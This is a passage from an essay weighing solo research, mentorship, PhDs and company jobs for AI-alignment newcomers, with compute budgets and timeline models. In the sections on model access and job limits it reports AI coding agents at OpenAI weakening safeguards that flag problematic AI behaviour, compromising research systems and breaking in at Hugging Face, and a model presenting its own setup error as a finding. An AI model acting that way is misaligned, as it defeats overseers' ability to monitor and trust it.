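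They then proposed a new measure, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the scores. On this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested both measures on six collections of celebrated papers, including Nobel Prize-winning work. Depending on the collection, the new measure ranked a randomly chosen celebrated paper above an ordinary one 94 to 98% of the time, compared with 26 to 79% for the old index.

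In reply, *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) uses the example of a 1995 paper that helped win a Nobel Prize in Physics. That paper reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, from sodium atoms shortly after another group had made one from rubidium. The old index gives the sodium paper −0.55, which makes sense for a major extension of somebody else's discovery, but the new measure gives it +0.61. The sodium paper scores −0.59 against the rubidium paper but +0.89 and +0.96 against two little-cited papers on earlier techniques, and all three comparisons count equally in the new measure's average.

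This happens because a reference with far fewer citations than the paper can't lower its score much. If a paper has *N* citations and one of its references has *C*, their pairwise score is at least 1 − 2*C*/*N*. For a paper with 1,000 citations and a reference with 100, the minimum is 0.8, even if everyone who cites the reference also cites the paper. Very highly cited papers therefore tend to get high scores whether they replace earlier work or extend it. This may be a large part of why the new measure identifies prizewinners so well, and it could also raise the scores of large teams, whose papers usually attract more citations.

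The evidence from Lin and colleagues only partly supports the 2019 result. In 9.4 million articles, they found no consistent link between the old index and the number of references, which contradicts Huang and Xie. Among papers with equally long reference lists, they found that teams were more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental papers, defined as those with the lowest 5% of scores. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas, but it doesn't directly test whether small teams produce more of the most disruptive papers. Neither side of this dispute is much help to a newcomer choosing between working alone and joining a team of five.

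### Freedom to fail

Researchers can get freedom from flexible funding as well as from working alone. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied this kind of funding in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, funds biomedical scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is fairly forgiving at the first review. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually pays for a project the scientist has described in advance, over a shorter period, and is less forgiving at renewal.

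Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, giving more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group. They also tracked changes in each scientist's output. They estimated that HHMI funding raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, and they moved into new subjects more often. This is what one would expect if people with secure funding take more risks.

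HHMI also gives its scientists prestige and generous budgets, so tolerance of failure may not explain the whole difference. And a committee of experts chose them, perhaps partly because it could see that their work was about to succeed.

None of these scientists were beginners. They already ran university laboratories, had excellent records, and worked alongside colleagues and students. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has given grants to newcomers to alignment, also let people change topic, but it often paid for only six or twelve months at a time. Newcomers on these short grants had HHMI's freedom of topic without its security, which may have been what allowed HHMI's scientists to fail and try again.

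### How much carries over to alignment

Citations measure how much attention other researchers pay to a piece of work. In an established science, work that doesn't advance the field can attract attention for a while, but experiments tend to correct this. Alignment researchers can't yet test their ideas on the future systems that many of them worry about, so a popular mistake could last much longer. If John Wentworth is right that most of the field works on whatever gives quick results, a newcomer could follow a respected mentor, collect hundreds of citations and contribute nothing to the main problem. The studies of mentors are therefore better evidence about how to build a research career than about how to make AI safe, though a newcomer needs some kind of career to work on safety.

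The research on team size is an even poorer guide, because a small team isn't the same as a lone beginner. Many people who publish alone are professors with a salary, a doctorate and colleagues nearby. The data also exclude most failures. Huang and Xie dropped uncited papers and papers with fewer than five references. A grantee whose only output after a year was an unfinished forum post would not appear in the data. Someone could accept all of Wu and colleagues' 2019 findings and still think that most beginners should start with a supervisor.

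Good mentors choose strong students, which probably inflates every estimate of what mentors add. Ma and colleagues handled this bias best, because neither the students nor the mentors knew who would win a prize. The bias may be somewhat smaller in alignment because selection at MATS is noisy, though mentors there may still be good at turning away the weakest applicants.

The strongest agreement among the studies is that experience came before independence. The scientists who gained by leaving their mentor's topics had first had a mentor, the lone inventors who beat teams had collaborated before, and HHMI gave freedom to people who had already proved themselves. The evidence in favour of independence therefore comes mostly from people who had already learned to do research. It doesn't show that a beginner who starts alone will fail, because hardly any of the data follow such people from the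 start.

Newcomers who want to work alone on something unusual also face a timing problem. The students of future prizewinners took about ten years to pull ahead, and small teams' advantage on the disruption index took about as long to appear. Alignment grants usually run out within a year. Even a researcher with a good unusual idea will probably have to apply for more money or a job long before many people have noticed it, and will need other evidence of ability by then.

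## Computing power, model access and freedom inside and outside laboratories

How much a newcomer can finish before their funding runs out depends partly on their tools. A few years ago, these were mostly graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. Now they also include coding agents, AI systems that write code and run experiments with little supervision. Researchers at the largest companies use far more of both than any grantee could afford.

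### The spending gap

In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, about $42,000, would have covered that for 17.5 days if all of it were spent on AI. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the same grant would have lasted less than two days.

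The gap has been widening. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a median of a little over $600 in mid-August. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the same trend.

However, these figures exaggerate OpenAI's advantage. They are based on public prices for its AI use, which may be well above what that use costs the company. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. And the total rises whenever people switch to a more expensive model, whether or not their research improves.

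The agents also often fail. Working unaided in October, they finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They did best at monitoring training runs for problems, succeeding 79% of the time, but few independent researchers have training runs big enough to need monitoring.

Newcomers can pay for many of the same models that laboratories use, and a better model can save a lot of time. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. But METR had chosen the task and the measure of success, and independent researchers have to choose both themselves.

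AI agents can't make up for a lack of computing power. The OpenRSI Index, which tests agents on developing new models, includes a task that takes 18,432 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a single run costs about $55,000. A lone newcomer can't do research that requires training large models repeatedly.

### A project one person can afford

Much alignment research doesn't involve training a large model. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download a model, study its internals and train it further. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes, which fits on one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

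Suppose a newcomer wants to know whether a lie detector built for one model works on others. They record the internal activity of five open-weight models while each gives honest and dishonest answers. They then fit a simple statistical test to one model, try it on the other four, and check whether harmless fiction sets it off. A plausible budget for two months would be:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
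|---|---|---|
| Rented processor | 400 hours at $3 | $1,200 |
| Difficult coding and analysis | 40 tasks for Claude Fable 5.2 at $26.54 | $1,062 |
| Routine coding | Two months of an agent subscription at $200 | $400 |
| Grading the models' answers | 20,000 answers, with 1,000 tokens read and 100 written for each | $240 |
| Reruns after mistakes | Processor and grading costs again | $1,440 |
| **Research costs** | | **$4,342** |
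| Living costs | Two months at $80,000 a year | $13,333 |
| **Total** | | **$17,675** |

The $26.54 is Fable 5.2's cost per task on a set of demanding benchmarks, according to O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*. The grading cost uses Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million tokens (words or parts of words) read and $40 per million written. The other prices and all the quantities are assumptions. A careful researcher could spend less by using the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks is about as good for most purposes.

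The research itself costs less than the median OpenAI researcher's AI use over two days. Living costs are three times as high, so newcomers who want to do this kind of project mainly need funding for their time. Someone who kept their job and worked in the evenings could do it for under $5,000, though it would take much longer than two months.

The budget depends heavily on model size. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 25 H100s at the same precision, and running them for 400 hours would cost $30,000. Newcomers should therefore find out whether they can answer their question with a small model before they apply for funding.

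University researchers may pay less for model access. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academics free access to its most advanced ChatGPT models, but a newcomer without a university post would presumably not qualify.

### AI in place of colleagues

AI already provides some of the help that researchers used to get from colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help, which OpenAI attributes to the use of agents.

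Independent researchers probably gain more than employees do from being able to ask AI models for help, since they had no colleagues nearby to ask. It may also help people who are embarrassed to ask another person. Jay Bailey, who was reluctant to ask for help with his interpretability project, might have been more willing to ask an AI model.

OpenAI's researchers still do most of the high-level planning themselves and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Between January and July, they also intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. A beginner may let an agent carry on in the wrong direction when an experienced researcher would know to step in.

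In a survey described by EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. This suggests that agents are very valuable to people who already have colleagues, but it doesn't show that someone could do without colleagues.

### AI in place of a mentor

A mentor's judgement is harder to replace than technical help. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output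 to better work by people.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from the October round that a beginner could easily miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A mentor would probably have asked whether the setup was at fault before a beginner could publish the result.

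AI also has trouble coming up with new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of processor time. Owen and Bye tested only one technique, but the result gives newcomers little reason to expect an agent to supply the originality they lack.

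AI can probably do much of the work mentors do in finding earlier research, and some of what they do in finding flaws in results. It is less reliable at judging whether an idea deserves another month of work, especially if it helped write the plan. Newcomers can also rephrase a question until AI gives the answer they hoped for, which is harder to do with a mentor who remembers their previous discussions.

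Agents could make poor judgement more harmful by letting beginners produce results faster than they learn to check them. Suppose 10% of a beginner's ideas are right and experiments confirm all of them, but sloppy experiments also make 15% of the wrong ideas look right. The beginner can't tell the real successes from the false ones.

| | Ideas tested | Real successes | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|
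| Without agents | 4 | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| With agents | 20 | 2 | 2.7 |
| With agents and a mentor who catches two-thirds of the false successes | 20 | 2 | 0.9 |

With agents, the beginner has five times as many real successes, but more than half of the apparent successes are still false. Other people then have to find the false ones, and an employer who spots one may stop reading. If AI criticism caught two-thirds of the errors, it would help as much here as the mentor does.

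Newcomers can test an AI critic before relying on it by giving it several old project plans whose outcomes they know but the model probably doesn't, and checking whether its objections predict which ones failed. These models are also improving quickly. The best average in Epoch's tests was 65% in October, so if the two rounds are comparable, Fable 5.2's 82% is a large gain in less than a month.

### Questions that need a company's access

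Independent researchers can also lack information. Transformer observes that AI companies increasingly do their own safety work. When they keep their newest designs and training methods secret, an outsider may spend a year studying a kind of model that is already outdated, or repeat an experiment that a company ran but never published. How much this matters depends on the research question.

| Access needed | Example of a question | Who can work on it |
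|---|---|---|
| None | When will two different minds form the same concepts? | Anyone with the mathematics |
| A toy model | How does a network pack in more concepts without confusing them? | Anyone with a computer |
| Open weights | Does a lie detector for one model work on another? | Anyone with a modest budget |
| A commercial model | Do agents cheat when a task is impossible? | Any customer, on the developer's terms |
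| Training data and intermediate versions | When in training did a model start to hide its reasoning? | Anyone for the few models whose developers publish these, otherwise staff |
| An unreleased model | Is the next model better at evading monitors? | Staff and invited evaluators |
| Internal deployments | Do a company's own agents undermine its safeguards? | Staff and invited evaluators |

John Wentworth's theory needs no access to models, Nanda's grokking paper used a toy model, and Hoagy Cunningham's group used open weights. Good independent work is possible without a company's permission. But outside researchers could hardly have answered the questions in the last two rows, so their successes on other questions don't show that those two rows matter less.

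According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported on October 20 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Someone without access to OpenAI's internal deployments couldn't have discovered this. They could build a similar situation with open-weight agents and test which safeguards hold up, but they would have to guess how closely it resembled the real one.

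Even sound research from outside a company makes its models safer only if someone at the company uses it. Staff are more likely to adopt methods they already understand, which gives researchers inside the company an advantage. Cunningham and colleagues probably benefited because people at Anthropic were already working on the same idea.

Companies could narrow the information gap by showing private research to outsiders who agree to keep it secret. Established researchers with secure funding might accept such terms. Beginners would gain less, because they would take on some of a job's restrictions without its salary and might have no public work to show future employers.

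### Limits that come with a job

Employees get better access, but their employer can decide what they study, what they publish and whom they talk to, and can cut off their tools. On July 20, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems, it temporarily shut down a service that researchers used for training. In August it restricted its new Astra model to more secure systems, and OpenAI reports that it allocated 59% fewer processors to experiments on models of that class in the following week. The company had good reasons, but somebody whose project depended on Astra would have had to wait or change topic, while a newcomer studying an open-weight model on a rented processor would not have been affected.

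The best-known recent dispute over outside contact also involves OpenAI. On October 9, 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, but said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

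The three dismissed researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

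Outsiders can't tell who is right, because they haven't seen what the researchers shared or the exact rules OpenAI says they broke. Both sides could be partly right, if the researchers broke a rule while doing what they took to be their job. We also can't tell from this case how often such dismissals happen, since news outlets don't report on the safety researchers who talk to evaluators without trouble. The case doesn't show that OpenAI was abandoning safety work either. By the company's own rough measure, the work its researchers put into safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because of new hires and the Hugging Face incident.

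All three handled more sensitive matters than a junior contributor usually would. For a newcomer, the more common risk is doing a year of good work that they can't show anyone. Before accepting a job, they can ask who approves publications, how long approval usually takes, and what they may discuss with outside researchers.

Nonprofits and universities often allow more openness. METR publishes notes by individual staff that get less review than its formal research and don't necessarily reflect the organisation's views. University researchers need publications for their careers, so a group that kept everything secret would have trouble attracting students. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also a nonprofit, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default. A mentor on a training programme can also ask for secrecy, as Bailey's did.

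Independent researchers can publish without asking anyone, but nobody has to warn them if a result could help people do harm. Funders can also limit their freedom, since a grantee who ignores a funder's preferred directions may not get a second grant. Many independent researchers rely on the companies they might want to criticise. Cunningham's group, for example, used credits from OpenAI. Researchers who hope to be hired by one of these companies may also avoid criticising it, even though no contract forbids them to.

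## How career advice changed from 2018 to 2026

Most newcomers rely partly on advice from people already in the field when they decide whether to work alone, so it helps to know when the adviser gave it, to whom, and from what position. Between 2018 and 2026, the standard recommendation seems to have changed from a PhD of about five years to a career change of about three months. Circumstances did change, but much of the contrast comes from advisers writing for people who wanted different jobs.

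### Learn first, contribute later

In 2018, people who cared about AI safety often heard that they should go into mainstream AI research so they would be around to help. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought this was bad general advice. In an email that the recipient published with his permission, he predicted that these people would feel pressure to pretend their work was relevant to safety. He also predicted that companies would fill up with concerned staff and everyone would wrongly assume somebody was dealing with the problem. He had seen environmentalists do something similar, studying the roots of an obscure tree and telling themselves they were working on climate change.

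Critch therefore advised junior researchers to get into a good graduate school for AI and learn whatever they needed to understand safety themselves. He told them not to worry about whether their results helped anyone else, or to choose work for its effect on the world, until they were able to contribute. He set no deadline for this learning stage. One reader replied that some people learn a lot as students and then get lost when they face a problem nobody has written about. Critch's advice partly allows for this, since he thought students could learn by producing things of little value to others.

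Rohin Shah, who has a PhD from Berkeley and works at Google DeepMind, wrote in *FAQ* (2021) that contributors, whom he called "helpers", need less education than research leads. He said leads often need a PhD because their skills are hard to learn elsewhere, though mentorship programmes and independent research are possible substitutes.

In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022) built on Shah's distinction to advise people who already accepted the case for alignment work but hadn't started doing any. Rogers-Smith called a PhD the default path for leads, but thought it most important to have a great researcher as a mentor and a chance to practise research. He advised students to work on whatever interested their supervisor, because pursuing their own ideas so early was risky and usually meant little mentoring. Like Critch, he told them not to worry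 about whether these first projects helped with alignment.

A passage that Rogers-Smith adapted from Shah mentions ten people without PhDs who were working as research leads in April 2022 and were clearly worth funding. It adds that several of them might do much better work in five years if they got a PhD instead. A newcomer could cite these people as evidence for either getting a PhD or skipping one.

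Some people already rejected the PhD as a default. In June 2022, a commenter in the discussion *What's the causal effect of a PhD?* argued that people could learn most of the same skills in industry with less suffering. Another participant thought the effect on research taste depended entirely on the supervisor. Shah disagreed, saying that students also learn from each other and from seeing which of their own projects work. He put the chance that a PhD at Berkeley improves someone's taste at about 95%, but that estimate counts even a slight improvement after five years of work, and he admitted that he didn't know other universities well.

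Individuals could get funding more easily in those years. Rogers-Smith told readers they could apply for grants to replicate papers, do research at a university that couldn't pay them, or spend a year as a research assistant. Wentworth encouraged independent work in 2021 and Hobbhahn urged caution about it in 2022, both during this period, so easier funding can't explain why they disagreed. Wentworth wanted people who could find new concepts, while Hobbhahn was thinking about what most beginners can do.

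### Mentors, and a review that aged

By 2023, the main worry was a shortage of mentors. In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, called alignment "mentorship-constrained". He advised people with little research experience to make finding the best mentor their main priority, even if the mentor worked outside alignment. He wrote that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, and that anyone excited to try should choose research with fast feedback.

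Ngo differed from Critch and Rogers-Smith on one point. He thought students should make sure their supervisor would be excited about some kind of alignment-relevant project. Critch had let students put off alignment-relevant work, but Ngo thought they might not have time, because PhDs are long and transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) might arrive soon.

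Ngo's warning about purely conceptual research applied to junior researchers. Senior researchers may be able to think about solutions at a high level because they have intuitions from years of practical work, which juniors lack. Ngo's advice conflicts only partly with Wentworth's view that the field most needs new concepts, since Wentworth also wanted people with a lot of technical training.

In 2023, 80,000 Hours also replaced its career review with a longer one. The earlier review described a PhD in machine learning at a good school as the usual first step, though engineers could manage without one. The new review kept the PhD as practically the default for leads but stressed that many roles don't require one. It added that many people try to learn independently, which is "fairly tough for many" because they have less structure and mentorship.

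A copy of the 80,000 Hours review saved in August 2026 still contained that sentence word for word. It also kept nearly all the advice on PhDs, including the claim that the decision "doesn't depend (much) on timelines" (estimates of when transformative AI will arrive). The organisation had updated other parts, adding mentions of newer research areas, a well-known training course, and two offices, in London and Berkeley, that can host independent researchers.

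The advice on timelines assumes that transformative AI could plausibly arrive by the end of the 2030s. But in 2025, 80,000 Hours changed its whole strategy because it thought companies could plausibly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030. A reader in 2026 could therefore find two different time horizons on the same website. The PhD advice may still be right, but the fact that it was still there in 2026 isn't evidence that anyone had reconsidered it.

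These sources are also less independent of each other than they look. Rogers-Smith copied material from Shah, Adam Gleave and Neel Nanda, and got feedback from all three and from Ngo. 80,000 Hours says its review, which Gleave and Shah reviewed, is based largely on Rogers-Smith's guide. The sources' agreement about PhDs therefore reflects the shared views of a few people who consulted each other more than it reflects several separate judgements.

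### Gleave and Nanda on the PhD

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, makes the fullest case for the degree. It appeared by 2024 and mainly gives the opinion of Gleave, who has a PhD from Berkeley and runs the nonprofit FAR.AI. He was writing for people who want to become research leads with their own agenda, and he says a PhD isn't the best preparation for most other jobs in AI safety.

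Gleave estimates that becoming a lead takes about five years. Like Nanda, he values mentors because they can judge ideas quickly, but he wants students to learn from several professors and senior colleagues as well as their supervisor. Students can tell they are making progress when they start to disagree with their supervisor for good reasons. Their funding lasts three to five years, long enough to try at least two ambitious agendas.

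Independent researchers have as much freedom as PhD students, but by default they have no mentor. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. His minimum adds up to 130 hours over a five-year PhD, compared with 12 hours in a 12-week programme that provides an hour a week.

Managers often set the agenda for salaried contributors, and the staff of alignment nonprofits may be too junior to mentor them well. Gleave still recommends starting with a year or two in such a job, especially to learn engineering. He also thinks the best option on one career path is usually far better than a typical option on another, so an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD in a weak department where nobody works on safety.

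Gleave concedes that a PhD does little to teach students whether a result matters for safety. In the comments on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, one critic said many PhDs teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud. A defender replied that even a mediocre supervisor will insist on basics such as comparing results with a baseline, repeating runs and reporting uncertainty. These basics are often missing from work by AI safety researchers with neither a PhD nor close mentoring.

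Another commenter had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after publishing machine-learning papers with little mentoring. At OpenAI, their manager mentored them and they explored their own research directions. They warned readers not to generalise from such an unusual case, but it shows that a company can sometimes provide both the supervision and the freedom that Gleave wants from a PhD.

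Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind without a PhD, and thinks his career would have been far less successful if he had tried to get one. He admits this biases him, and says the degree is right for some people. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he said people wrongly assume they have to finish a PhD. He would treat a PhD as a place to learn, and leave when something better came along.

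Nanda's own timetable for newcomers to interpretability, from the same year, is much shorter. They spend at most a month, or about 200 hours, on the basics. Then they do small projects of one to five days each for two to four weeks, and spend at least an hour after each one working out what went wrong. These projects don't have to be original or public. After that they move gradually to longer projects, choose questions more carefully and write up the results. Finding a mentor should be a major priority throughout, though they can start without one.

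A newcomer could therefore begin a serious project within two months. Nanda's two months is the time needed to start doing research, which is compatible with Gleave's five years to become good at setting an agenda. Nanda also says that interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone, because experiments need few resources and produce results quickly. His timetable isn't meant to prepare people for a job at a large company, where the engineering standard is much higher.

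They disagree about whether people should commit to one institution for years while developing research taste. Someone could follow Nanda's timetable and then start a PhD with a better idea of what to study and which supervisor to choose.

### A career change in three months

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, gave advice for a much wider audience in an interview by Qureshi recorded on 7 May 2026, while he was promoting a new book on careers. He said that almost anyone could help the world manage the arrival of advanced AI, and that people could move into the field within months. He advised them to do some essential reading and a short course, choose a broad path, ask people at the organisations they want to join how to become strong candidates, apply widely, and build something they can show employers.

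Todd recommends *How to get into AI safety in 3 months*, a guide by Matt Beard, who advises people on careers at 80,000 Hours. Beard has spoken to hundreds of people who want to reduce risks from AI, and thinks efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety in three months. He suggests reading for half an hour a day, then testing different kinds of work over a weekend or a few evenings. He sees independent projects as a way to practise and get noticed, and tells people to start publishing without waiting for permission.

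Three months is an optimistic estimate for a beginner who wants to do research. Todd said people could find a role in a couple of months, but he was talking largely about operations, communications and policy. Beard says people without much relevant experience might first need an intermediate job for a year. He also reports that almost everyone he advised who found work had followed steps like his, but he doesn't say how many people followed them without finding work.

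Applying can also take a long time, because even programmes much less selective than MATS reject most applicants. According to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, about 20% of people who applied to three to five projects in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a part-time online programme, got in.

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* draws the opposite conclusion from similar worries about time. Its writer began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025 and prioritized applications for about seven months, with discouraging results. The writer now advises people in this position to find something that needs doing and do it, provided they can motivate themselves, have enough savings and expect transformative AI soon. Short timelines can therefore be a reason to work independently if the alternative is another six months of applying.

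*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a technical AI safety PhD in Germany, is more cautious. It lists independent research among the alternatives but calls it "a very risky path" on which most people struggle. The writer prefers companies because staff there hear about urgent problems sooner and are more likely to see their solutions adopted.

The same essay gives an unusual argument for doing a PhD. An AI safety organisation that loses one candidate will probably hire another who also cares about safety, whereas a university might give the place to someone with no interest in it. A safety-minded student may therefore add more to total safety research by taking a PhD place than by taking a job.

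### Different readers, different answers

| Adviser | Position at the time | Intended reader | Recommendation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2018 | Berkeley researcher | Junior researchers worried about AI | Graduate school, then contribute | People who claim relevance too early fool themselves |
| Shah, 2021 | DeepMind researcher with a PhD | People choosing a research role | Usually a PhD for leads | Research skills are hard to learn elsewhere |
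| Wentworth, 2021 | Independent, on grants | Technically trained people who like working without a template | Independent research | The field needs new concepts |
| Rogers-Smith, 2022 | Compiler of others' advice | Newcomers convinced that alignment matters | PhD for leads, engineering practice for contributors | Leads need mentoring and practice |
| Hobbhahn, 2022 | Doctoral student | People considering a period alone | Join a suitable programme if possible | Few beginners can direct themselves |
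| Ngo, 2023 | OpenAI governance researcher | Students and early-career people | Find the best mentor and do practical work | Mentors are scarce |
| 80,000 Hours, 2023 | Career-advice nonprofit | Possible technical researchers | PhD for most leads, other routes for contributors | Personal fit matters more than speed |
| Gleave and colleagues, by 2024 | Gleave: head of a nonprofit, with a PhD | Future research leads | A PhD with a strong supervisor | It offers years of mentoring and freedom |
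| Nanda, 2025 | DeepMind team leader without a PhD | Newcomers to interpretability | Brief study, short projects, then longer ones with a mentor | People learn research by doing it |
| Todd, 2026 | Co-founder of 80,000 Hours | Almost anyone | Retrain and apply within months | Time may be short |
| Beard, 2026 | Career adviser | People from many backgrounds | Test several kinds of work, publish and apply | Employers need evidence of ability |

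Advisers tend to recommend something like their own route. Shah and Gleave have PhDs and think well of them, while Nanda does not have one and is doubtful about them. They may know their own route best, but since all three succeeded, each has seen their own path work and has not seen how they would have done on another.

The change looks much smaller when we compare only advice for the same kind of reader. For future research leads, a PhD was the usual recommendation in 2018 and still had strong support in 2024, though some advisers disagreed throughout. Shah and Rogers-Smith never thought contributors needed a PhD. In every period, most advisers were wary of beginners doing research without a mentor, and Wentworth's invitation to do so was an exception even in 2021. Few of the jobs Todd and Beard have in mind are research leadership roles, so their three-month timeline didn't replace Gleave's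 five-year one.

Critch and Rogers-Smith let beginners postpone work on alignment, but later advisers wanted them to do relevant work sooner. Newcomers also gained options between a degree and a job. Critch could point them to graduate school in 2018, Rogers-Smith could add a competitive bootcamp in 2022, and Beard could send them to long lists of fellowships by 2026.

### What short timelines do to the choice

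Training is harder to justify when there may be little time left to use it. If transformative AI arrives in ten years and safety research done after that has no value, a five-year PhD leaves five years of work. The PhD then has to make each of those years at least twice as valuable to match starting a useful job now. If transformative AI arrives in five years instead, the PhD can't match the job because it leaves no time to use the training.

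Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, however. A commenter on Gleave's essay pointed out that people confuse "in about ten years" with "probably within ten years". If the second is right, it could arrive next year or in nine years, and someone who waits five years before doing useful research might miss their chance.

As a simple model, suppose the chance that transformative AI hasn't yet arrived halves every *H* years. Ignoring retirement, *t* years of training reduce expected useful working time to 2^(−*t*/*H*) of what it would have been. For the training to be worthwhile, each later year must therefore be worth at least 2^(*t*/*H*) times as much as a year of work without it. The table shows this break-even multiplier.

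| Choice, compared with a useful job now | *H* = 2 years | *H* = 5 years | *H* = 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of retraining | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| A solo year that produces only skill | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| A five-year PhD that produces only skill | 5.66 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| A five-year PhD whose research is half as useful as the job | 3.33 | 1.50 | 1.21 |

Todd cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who estimated a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. If the risk were constant from May 2026, *H* would be about two years. Someone who accepts this estimate and thinks human safety research will stop mattering once AI research is automated would put the chance of running out of time before finishing a five-year PhD at 82%. If skills were the degree's only benefit, it would have to make them more than five times as productive to be worthwhile.

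With an *H* of ten years, the PhD needs to raise the value of later work by only 41%, compared with 100% if transformative AI is certain to arrive in ten years. The figure is lower because transformative AI might take 20 or 30 years, which would give a trained researcher a long time to benefit. 80,000 Hours similarly says that uncertainty reduces the expected loss from delay. In reply to the commenter who worried about waiting, someone suggested that a PhD might make a person's research three times as good. That would be enough if *H* is five years, but not if it is two.

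A solo year is easier to justify than a PhD on any timeline. But at an *H* of two years, it still has to improve later work by 41% to be worthwhile, and a beginner who spends the year on one failed idea may not improve that much. If an employer would teach the same skills, taking the job sooner is clearly better. Short timelines also favour projects on today's models with results that people can use within months, and this emphasis hurts theorists most.

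Most newcomers can't start a useful job immediately, although these comparisons assume they can. Someone who would otherwise spend two years applying before getting a job gives up only three years of useful work by doing a five-year PhD. With an *H* of five years, the break-even value then falls from 2.00 to 1.52. But preparing to apply for a PhD can also add time. Rogers-Smith thought applicants to a top-20 machine-learning department needed roughly one workshop paper as first author and one conference paper as about third author. Getting those might take a year or more as a research assistant.

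Todd gives another reason not to plan only for the earliest AGI date. He describes three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and thinks people should consider when they could have the most influence. A senior government official could do a lot in the next two years, but a new graduate might have little to offer by then. The graduate could reasonably prepare for a slower scenario even if they think a fast one is more likely.

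For example, suppose there is an even chance that transformative AI arrives in 3 years or in 30. Starting work now gives an average of 16.5 useful years (half of 3 plus half of 30). Doing a five-year PhD first gives 12.5, because it leaves no useful years in the fast case and 25 in the slow one. The degree is worthwhile if it makes the researcher at least 32% more productive. But fewer people would have time to work on safety in the fast case, so each year of work there might matter more. If each of those years were worth five times as much, the PhD would have to raise productivity by at least 80%.

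The case for longer training also rests on students being able to leave. 80,000 Hours notes that someone who learns that time is short can drop out fairly easily, and that a student with a good mentor and topic can do useful work throughout. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* agrees that quitting is underrated, but describes many students staying too long because leaving felt like failure. Before starting the PhD, the writer had planned to reconsider it later, which made leaving easier.

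### Which changes made the difference

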